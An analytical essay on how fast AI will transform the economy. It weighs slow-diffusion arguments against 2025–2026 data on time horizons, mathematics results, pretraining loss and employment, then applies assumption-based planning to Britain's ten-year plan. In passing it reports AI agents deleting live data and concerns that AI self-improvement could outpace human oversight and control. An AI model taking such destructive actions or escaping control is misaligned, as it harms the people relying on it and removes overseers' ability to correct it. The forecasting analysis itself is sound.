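Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of self-improvement somewhat. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. By July 2026 Narayanan described it as achievable in the lab, and said his framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", giving self-improvement as an example. *AGI is not a milestone* had already said that self-improvement might cause some discontinuities in impact, even with slow diffusion. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation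 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

Narayanan also now agrees that AGI is here in one sense. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without getting any better, once people overcome the obstacles to using them. But he expects that to take a couple of decades. Kapoor and colleagues still hold that the pace of adoption will depend on how fast people and organisations change.

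Two of their views about capability look shakier. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity. A month later, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's solutions to important open problems in mathematics had helped change his mind about what the models can do. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and Narayanan had said that AI would do best at that kind of work.

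The other is a prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. About a year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. The prediction has held so far, but I wouldn't be surprised if it failed in 2027.

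Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. That is a reason not to average their view with the opposing one. If one view implies major change by 2032 and the other by 2050, a plan built around 2041 suits neither.

### Three ways diffusion could go faster

The most direct reply is that AI could do the slow work of adoption itself. Adoption takes time partly because people have to connect new systems to old databases, write down what experienced staff know and test the result. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to be recorded at work, then train the next model on the recordings. If that worked for every task, no stage of adoption would have to move at human speed. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*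 raises a related doubt about the history. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, but it is unclear where they would go if AI took over that work too.

AI companies are already trying to shorten the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as John Deere, the farm-machinery maker, put AI to use. They read this as a sign that AI companies have accepted that diffusion takes hard work. The engineers also do some of that work for customers, and AI may later take over part of the engineers' job.

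Reliability is harder to fix from outside. An agent that scores 70 per cent on a test may succeed every time at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so an organisation can hand those over. Or it may fail unpredictably 30 per cent of the time at any task, so someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team measured this difference in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

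Getting permission to adopt AI is harder still. American air traffic control runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the consequences of not modernising it. A cleverer AI could write the new software, but it couldn't make the parties agree to switch. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise doubt that AGI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". So theahura's reply is a strong answer to the objection about the cost of integration, but a weak one to objections about law, liability and politics.

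Competition can speed up adoption when existing organisations are slow to change. A new firm can build its procedures around AI from the start, just as a new factory could be built without shafts and belts. If it undercuts the old firms, the industry changes as fast as customers switch, even if no old firm reorganises. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in AGI can add to the pressure, since firms and governments that expect it will want to be first. Narayanan answers that many companies that rushed to automate have since run into problems, including agents that deleted live data. Such problems should slow careless firms more than careful ones. Competition does little to speed up adoption where newcomers need a licence or where the state pays for the service.

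Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption by the people affected, and cyberattacks are the obvious example. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risks arise when someone deploys AI, but that person may be an attacker. Some legal uses are similar. Narayanan observes that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, and a court would have to deal with the extra cases even if its own staff still worked on paper. His distinction between capability and power doesn't help the court, because other people decide what power to give the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to meet such dangers with resilience, an approach that allows for threats arriving before the victim has adapted.

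### Programmers and firms in 2025 and 2026

Software is the best place to test the argument, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

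On the fast view, this shows that a large workforce can change how it works without waiting for a new generation of staff when managers insist. On the slow view, the firm sped up one step, and the people who review the code became the next bottleneck. Developers under orders can also produce more pull requests by splitting one change into two. The steady reversal rate is some reassurance about quality, but it doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

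Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

That gap is close to what one would expect from Narayanan's account of software work. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering and maintaining it, and says that writing was only about a third of the total. If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the time per release falls by 21 per cent and releases rise by 27 per cent. Even if writing took no time, releases would rise by only 50 per cent. The match is partly luck, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and coding activity is a rough measure of speed. A planner can still watch how the gap changes.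 If AI starts to take over the deciding and delivering as well, releases should begin to catch up with coding activity. If releases stay far behind while the models keep improving, that would support the slow view.

The weak growth in downloads fits the slow view too, since users have limited time to try new programs. On the fast view, it may just mean people are using AI to write software for themselves or their own firms, which nobody else downloads.

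In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence from software engineering is already enough to reject the idea that mass replacement begins once AI crosses a capability threshold. That goes too far, because the data cover AI that speeds up part of the job and are weak evidence about AI that could do all of it.

Surveys of firms find that AI use is wide but shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent in total over the next three years. Slow diffusion would produce these answers, but so would the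 early part of a J-curve, or AI that was still just short of being able to do whole jobs. Executives who judge the future by their last three years would not anticipate AI soon gaining that ability.

Adoption figures can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cited estimates that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, disputes how they used the figures. Hours were a fair measure of use when people typed questions into a chatbot, but they are a poor measure for agents. If an employee spends five minutes setting a task that the AI then works on all day, only the five minutes count as use.

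Adoption can also speed up when a supplier changes the product. About a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users and 7 per cent of paying ones used them on a given day, according to figures from Narayanan that O'Reilly quotes. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically, and use rose sharply. The year of delay supports the view that adoption is slow, but the rapid rise shows that some delays last only until a supplier changes a default setting.

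### Disagreements that the data can't settle

Better surveys would narrow this dispute without ending it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Fisher and Severini think the roots are philosophical. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", and trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what period one should make predictions about technology, and what path technological progress follows in the long run. (By AGI they mean, loosely, AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks.)

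Historical evidence is harder to interpret over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that each gives way to a steeper one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic can read the same history as a series of plateaus. Confident long-run forecasts have been wrong before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

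Narayanan and Kapoor don't fit neatly into either camp, since they expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. They differ from the transformationalists mainly over how long it will take. A planner can partly avoid that disagreement, because planning to 2036 requires only a view of what could delay or speed up adoption in one sector over ten years.

### Where a planner can count on slow diffusion

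Planners can most safely assume slow adoption where a step has a minimum length or where people outside the organisation have to agree to the change. Developing a medical treatment often requires trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, so a drug that AI designs in 2028 might not reach hospitals before the plan ends. Slow adoption is also a good assumption for air traffic control, and for jobs in which the law requires a human decision, as long as the law stays as it is. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could safely be made faster, and a government that took up the question could remove some of the delay. But a planner in such a sector would normally see a consultation or a draft law first.

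The speed of adoption also depends on how much harm mistakes would do. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working unsupervised, and handling high-stakes tasks. General-purpose agents should therefore work unsupervised first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A hospital can expect AI to draft letters long before it prescribes drugs unsupervised.

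Adoption may not take decades in software, or in other work that people do entirely on computers, sell without a licence and can check easily. A new competitor in these fields can skip the reorganisation that existing firms would need, and customers can switch within a contract period. Computer security is the clearest case, because attackers can use AI without their victims' cooperation. People can likewise use AI to prepare cases for courts and complaints offices, however slowly those institutions change their own procedures.

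Most organisations will need to assume slow adoption in some parts of a plan and fast adoption in others. A hospital can probably assume slow adoption when planning its operating theatres to 2036, if it checks every year or two whether the rules have changed. It would be unwise to make the same assumption when signing a ten-year contract for medical transcription, or to assume that its network will face only the attacks it faces today.

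## Checking the claim against past technologies and the data of 2025 and 2026

A hospital that expects slow change in its operating theatres and fast change in transcription needs rough probabilities to decide how much to spend in case it is wrong about either. The usual way to estimate a probability is to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it for evidence about the case at hand. Past technologies and past changes in economic growth provide the base rates for AI, which can then be adjusted using measurements from 2025 and 2026.

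### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the largest search for jumps, covering 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The increase of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

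AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least a century, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that passed both tests:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
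| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
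| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957–58 | speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These sizes depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, while the fastest ships took more than a week. But a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per kilogram, yet AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar.

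The choice of curve matters just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expected ships to grow linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic growth did not last, and roughly forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship. The explosive growth curves in models of AI research also head for infinity at a fixed date, so the ship example is a reason to be cautious about reading them literally.

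The transatlantic flight resembles the agency whose cases each took 40 hours. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then reflected all those years of progress at once. Someone could have seen this jump coming well in advance by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking the record alone.

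Several celebrated breakthroughs did not produce large jumps. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012. A change in the rate of progress sometimes matters more than the jump that begins it. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

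### From a count to a starting probability

About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. But many of the trends cover centuries, so the chance of a jump during a ten-year plan is far lower. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 per cent chance over ten years.

That is probably too high for an arbitrary trend, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound. But some errors could make the figures too low. The project examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, and long stretches of ancient history with poor data pull down any average per year.

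A rougher count avoids the first problem by starting from 50 technologies in Wikipedia's history of technology, whose compilers were not looking for discontinuities. Twelve of them (24 per cent) seem to have had a big discontinuity, and perhaps a third of those, or four technologies (8 per cent), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. One person classified the technologies by reading encyclopaedia articles. Among those that had a discontinuity, leaving out printing, the first came on average 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1 per cent a year for a technology that is going to have one. The probability that a given technology has a discontinuity within ten years is then 0.8 per cent using the 8 per cent figure, or 2.3 per cent using the 24 per cent figure.

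Two different methods give about a 1 or 2 per cent chance of a very large jump in any one trend over a ten-year plan. But most plans depend on more than one trend. If a plan depends on twenty unrelated trends, each with a 1 per cent chance of such a jump, the chance that at least one will jump is about 18 per cent.

### The older case against a jump at AGI

AI Impacts also considered whether AGI should be an exception to the low base rate. It reviewed a series of arguments for a jump and found none convincing. This review is now mainly of historical interest, since it dates from when AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program, was the impressive new system.

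One argument for a break with past trends was that developers could copy the first AGI millions of times. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer overnight, but it only replaces a slightly worse audio player. Another argument was that a feedback loop would cause an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world, so one would need a special reason to expect this one to.

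AI Impacts' list of evidence that would change its view is more useful today. One item was quantitative models of the feedback loop that pointed to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, though the results depend on disputed inputs. Another was a substantial jump in recent AI progress on a measure that people had already been working hard to improve. AI Impacts had not found one, but the mathematics results of 2026 probably qualify.

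### Changes in the world's growth rate

A jump in one technology need not change the economy much. For growth as a whole, the best-known source of a base rate is the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which describes the history of world output as a few long periods of steady growth. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 900 years once they farmed and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth therefore became nearly 300 times as fast in the first change and 60 times as fast in the second. A third change on the same scale would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

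That conclusion rests on only two events, and the data behind them are thin. Nobody recorded output for most of this history, so the early figures come from rough guesses at population and consumption per person.

Even the base rate depends on how one counts time. Two changes in roughly 10,000 years is 0.2 per cent per decade. Hanson's approach makes it more natural to count in doublings of the economy. Farming lasted for about ten doublings before industry took over. At 3 per cent annual growth, a decade contains a little under half a doubling, so if changes come about once every ten doublings, the chance of one is about 4 per cent per decade. That is about twenty times the first estimate, and the historical record isn't enough to choose between them.

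In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth explodes. If computers and software can easily replace workers, firms will spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper. Capital's share of national income should then climb towards 100 per cent, information technology should make up a rising share of capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found most such signs missing from American data and concluded that a singularity was not near.

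His data end before ChatGPT, so that verdict is out of date, but anyone can repeat the tests. They are most useful for checking the speed of change. If capital's share of income started at 40 per cent and rose by half a point a year, it would take 80 years to reach 80 per cent. At three points a year, it would take about 13. A ten-year plan would need to account for only the faster rise.

### AI time horizons

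The most widely quoted series on AI progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

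This breaks the trend. At the old pace, one hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026, and reaching 27 hours would have taken another thirteen months. If the new pace holds for two more years, the horizon will be about 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's work. If growth instead returns to the old pace, the horizon will be about 290 hours, or seven weeks of work.

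Being thirteen months ahead of trend falls far short of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts uses as its standard. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would take it from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person 70 working years. That standard suits ships and bridges, which improved slowly. Applied to AI, it would miss changes big enough to ruin most plans, so the low base rate for jumps is much less reassuring than it looks.

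ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. A more worrying possibility is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time too. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and estimated the rest.

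Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty, so a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its time horizon within that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could make progress look too fast while the best models were in that range, but it doesn't explain the pace since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

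The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far short of a 27-hour horizon.

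Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. But when a series doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about eighteen months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. Still, OpenAI's success rate on those tasks had doubled from 23 per cent in March, so AI's performance on real work is also improving quickly, from a lower level.

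Models have improved less at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it checked whether four measures of AI ability had accelerated. The three that had accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data to rule one out.

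### One acceleration or two?

In 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast as before. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the possibility of a second break. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change.

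In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist attributes the two doublings of pace in two years to two companies each doubling its pace once, by the same method, rather than to a process that feeds on itself. On this account, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, when it started training models to reason through problems by reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards successful answers. Anthropic's progress showed no break then, but it sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead. Nothing yet suggests a third doubling, on this account.

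dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that one can also fit Anthropic's scores with a single jump, at the release of a larger type of model called Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. It is hard to choose between these readings from outside, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. All three of them include a trend break. They disagree about its cause, and therefore about whether to expect another.

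### Pretraining loss

Before reinforcement learning, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out one internal model. On these lines, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

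Each year at the new rate puts OpenAI about six years further ahead of the old trend, so it was four to five years ahead nine months after the break. This looks like a very sharp trend break, but the finding is not robust. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that the new rate could be anywhere from four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the lines. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

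If the change is real, it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of research at once. Loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5 in 2022. If gw is right, the rate should drop back towards roughly that average once OpenAI has caught up. Catching up can't be the whole explanation if loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027.

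Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. So loss barely moved while models improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, loss fell sharply, but the capability indexes showed no matching break. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer. A model's capabilities matter more than its loss to a planner outside the AI industry.

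### Open problems in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics come closest to a true jump. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Those six months brought more solutions than the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

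By AI Impacts' measure, half a year brought more than 34 years of progress at the earlier rate, a jump of at least 33 years. Even at the rate of the best single year before 2026, which had four solutions, the same progress would have taken eight years. The solutions came from several systems and teams, so one might call this a short burst rather than a single step. The pace can't last, because at 64 problems a year the remaining 68 would all be solved within thirteen months.

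A larger set of problems better shows what the models can do reliably. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. Each result cost roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

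So the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. That rate is astonishing in research, because one success makes up for many failures that do little harm, and a computer can check which proofs are correct. A hospital can't let an AI prescribe drugs at that success rate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects such ideas to be useful eventually. The results matter to planners because AI may go from giving minor help to producing most of the new results within a year in other fields where failures do little harm and successes can be checked, such as finding security flaws or making software run faster.

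### Jobs and output

None of this is visible in national employment figures. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Hiring had stalled, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in a workforce of more than 150 million. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) gives Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply.

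Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count of these cuts leaves out people whom firms never hired. Still, total employment has not jumped or broken from its trend, and such a change would be hard to miss.

Output shows no break either. The American economy is growing nowhere near 10 per cent a year, let alone 30, and most executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect of AI on productivity. A smaller acceleration would be hard to detect. If AI raised growth from 2 to 3 per cent, output after a year would be only 1 per cent higher than otherwise, and growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

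These figures are good evidence that mass replacement of workers has not begun, but much weaker evidence about whether it will begin by 2030. Under both the weak-link models and slow diffusion, employment and output would look ordinary in 2026 even if a transformation followed, so a planner who waits for them to change will learn of the transformation late.

### Turning the evidence into odds

A planner can update a probability by writing it as odds and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In an invented example, a ministry starts with a 2 per cent chance, which lies between the two answers from Hanson's data, that world growth will break sharply upwards by 2036. That is odds of 1 to 49. The ministry judges that AI results like those of 2025 and 2026 would be five times as likely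 if such a break were coming, so the odds become 5 to 49, or about 9 per cent. It then judges that low unemployment in 2026 would be nine-tenths as likely if the break were coming, which lowers the probability to about 8 per cent.

The ministry could easily count the same evidence several times, because time horizons, capability scores, pretraining loss and mathematics all measure models from the same few companies, trained by similar methods. If it treated the four measures as independent and multiplied the odds by five for each, it would arrive at a probability of 93 per cent, which would be too high.

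The same results should move some other planners much further. A software firm asking whether AI will be able to do most of its programming by 2030 might start at 20 per cent. Since METR's tasks are close to its own work, it might use a ratio of 10, which would raise its estimate to 71 per cent. A builder of care homes asking the same question about nursing would use a ratio only slightly above 1.

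| Series | Latest reading | Jump, trend break or neither | How far it should move a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons | doubling every 3.6 months, against 7 before | trend break | far for software and other checkable computer work, less for other office work, little for physical work |
| Combined capability scores | pace doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025 | trend break at each company | little beyond the time horizons, which reflect the same models |
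| Pretraining loss | falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 | trend break, perhaps a temporary one | little, until the models of 2027 show whether it lasts |
| Most-discussed open problems in mathematics | 32 of 100 resolved in six months | jump | far where failures are cheap and computers can check answers, little elsewhere |
| US employment | 4.0 per cent unemployment, flat payrolls | neither | far on whether mass replacement has begun, very little on whether it will |
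| Output and productivity | ordinary growth, with most surveyed executives reporting no effect from AI | neither | far on whether explosive growth has begun, very little on the 2030s |

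## Finding the assumptions in a plan that AGI would break

A ministry that puts the chance of a sharp break in world growth at 8 per cent still has to work out which parts of its plan the break would ruin. Assumption-based planning is a method for doing this. Researchers at RAND developed it around 1990 while helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends, which suited the Cold War but not the years after.

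### From a long list to a short one

The method starts from an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. Few organisations write down all their assumptions, so planners also have to search documents, interview staff and watch how the organisation works.

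The planners then check whether each assumption is load-bearing and whether it is vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan. It is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period, even an unlikely one, would make it false. The planners keep only the assumptions that are both, and the later steps, such as hedging against an assumption's failure, deal only with those.

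James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The dinner can't happen without the guest, so the assumption that the guest will be available is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable if this is a first date, but fairly safe if the guest is the planner's spouse and the dinner is for their birthday.

An assumption can belong on the short list and still turn out to be true. In 1987 the RAND team noticed that a proposed military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The lead lasted, but it might not have, and the military changed the doctrine to make explicit how much the lead mattered.

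There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises the method has prevented, and he relies on cases from his own practice. Dewar and colleagues had argued earlier that the real test is whether planners find it useful. But making the short list takes little more than some people's time, so a planner risks little by trying it.

### Britain's ten-year plan

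Andy Burnham promised a ten-year plan for Britain in his first speech as prime minister, in July 2026. In November he told MPs that he would present it before Christmas, with more detail on a national care service (Taylor, Meakin-Durrant and Thompson, 2026, *Ten-year plan for Britain to be published before Christmas, Burnham says*). He had not presented it by 5 December, so for now an audit of the plan has to rely on speeches and press reports.

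Gopal (2026), in *The Lead Untangles*, lists reindustrialisation, social housing, devolution and control of water companies among the plan's expected subjects. He also cites a Sunday Times report that the plan will have three parts, on growing up, getting on and growing old, with sections on AI, childhood and pensions.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read from a letter by the directors of the government's AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also expected AI to bring huge gains to society within the next decade. He proposed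 four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The same day, he sent the committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

Liz Kendall, a former technology secretary from Burnham's own party, published her criticism, *Prepare or decline*, that morning. Kendall (2026) writes that AI has not been a top priority for the government and must be the "golden thread" running through the whole plan. She wants every department to have an AI minister with a strategy tied to the next spending review, just as every department had a Brexit minister when Britain left the European Union. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, gives more general advice in its comment *Andy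 Burnham's 10-year plan*. It urges Burnham to embed his vision throughout government and calls for "delivery architecture" to drive the change.

A separate AI section can give one minister a budget and a list of tasks, and if adoption takes decades, much of the plan may need nothing more. But Burnham's own evidence supports Kendall. If AI might escape human control, and might also bring huge gains within ten years, ministers can't sensibly plan policy on childhood, care and pensions for the same ten years as if AI were a separate subject.

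### Six assumptions to audit

Any plan of this kind probably relies on the assumptions in the table. The dates are rough judgements, and anyone who expects slow adoption would put the first three later.

| Assumption | What would break it | How soon | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages remain the main tax base | AI replaces many workers, and its owners pay little British tax | early 2030s at the earliest | pensions, care, benefits and most other spending |
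| Employers keep wanting graduates | AI does the work that firms give to new recruits | from about 2027 in computing and office work | university places, student loans, promises to young people |
| Skilled thinking stays expensive | AI does design, legal and analytical work for a small fraction of the price | already in parts of software and mathematics, later elsewhere | staffing, consultancy budgets, the cost of large projects |
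| Parliament has time to legislate | AI changes greatly while a bill is going through | already | new laws on water, care, benefits and AI itself |
| Few attackers are highly skilled | AI gives ordinary criminals expert help | already | every public service that runs online |
| Rivals gain strength slowly | AI research speeds up sharply in one country | late 2020s at the earliest | defence, trade, influence over AI rules |

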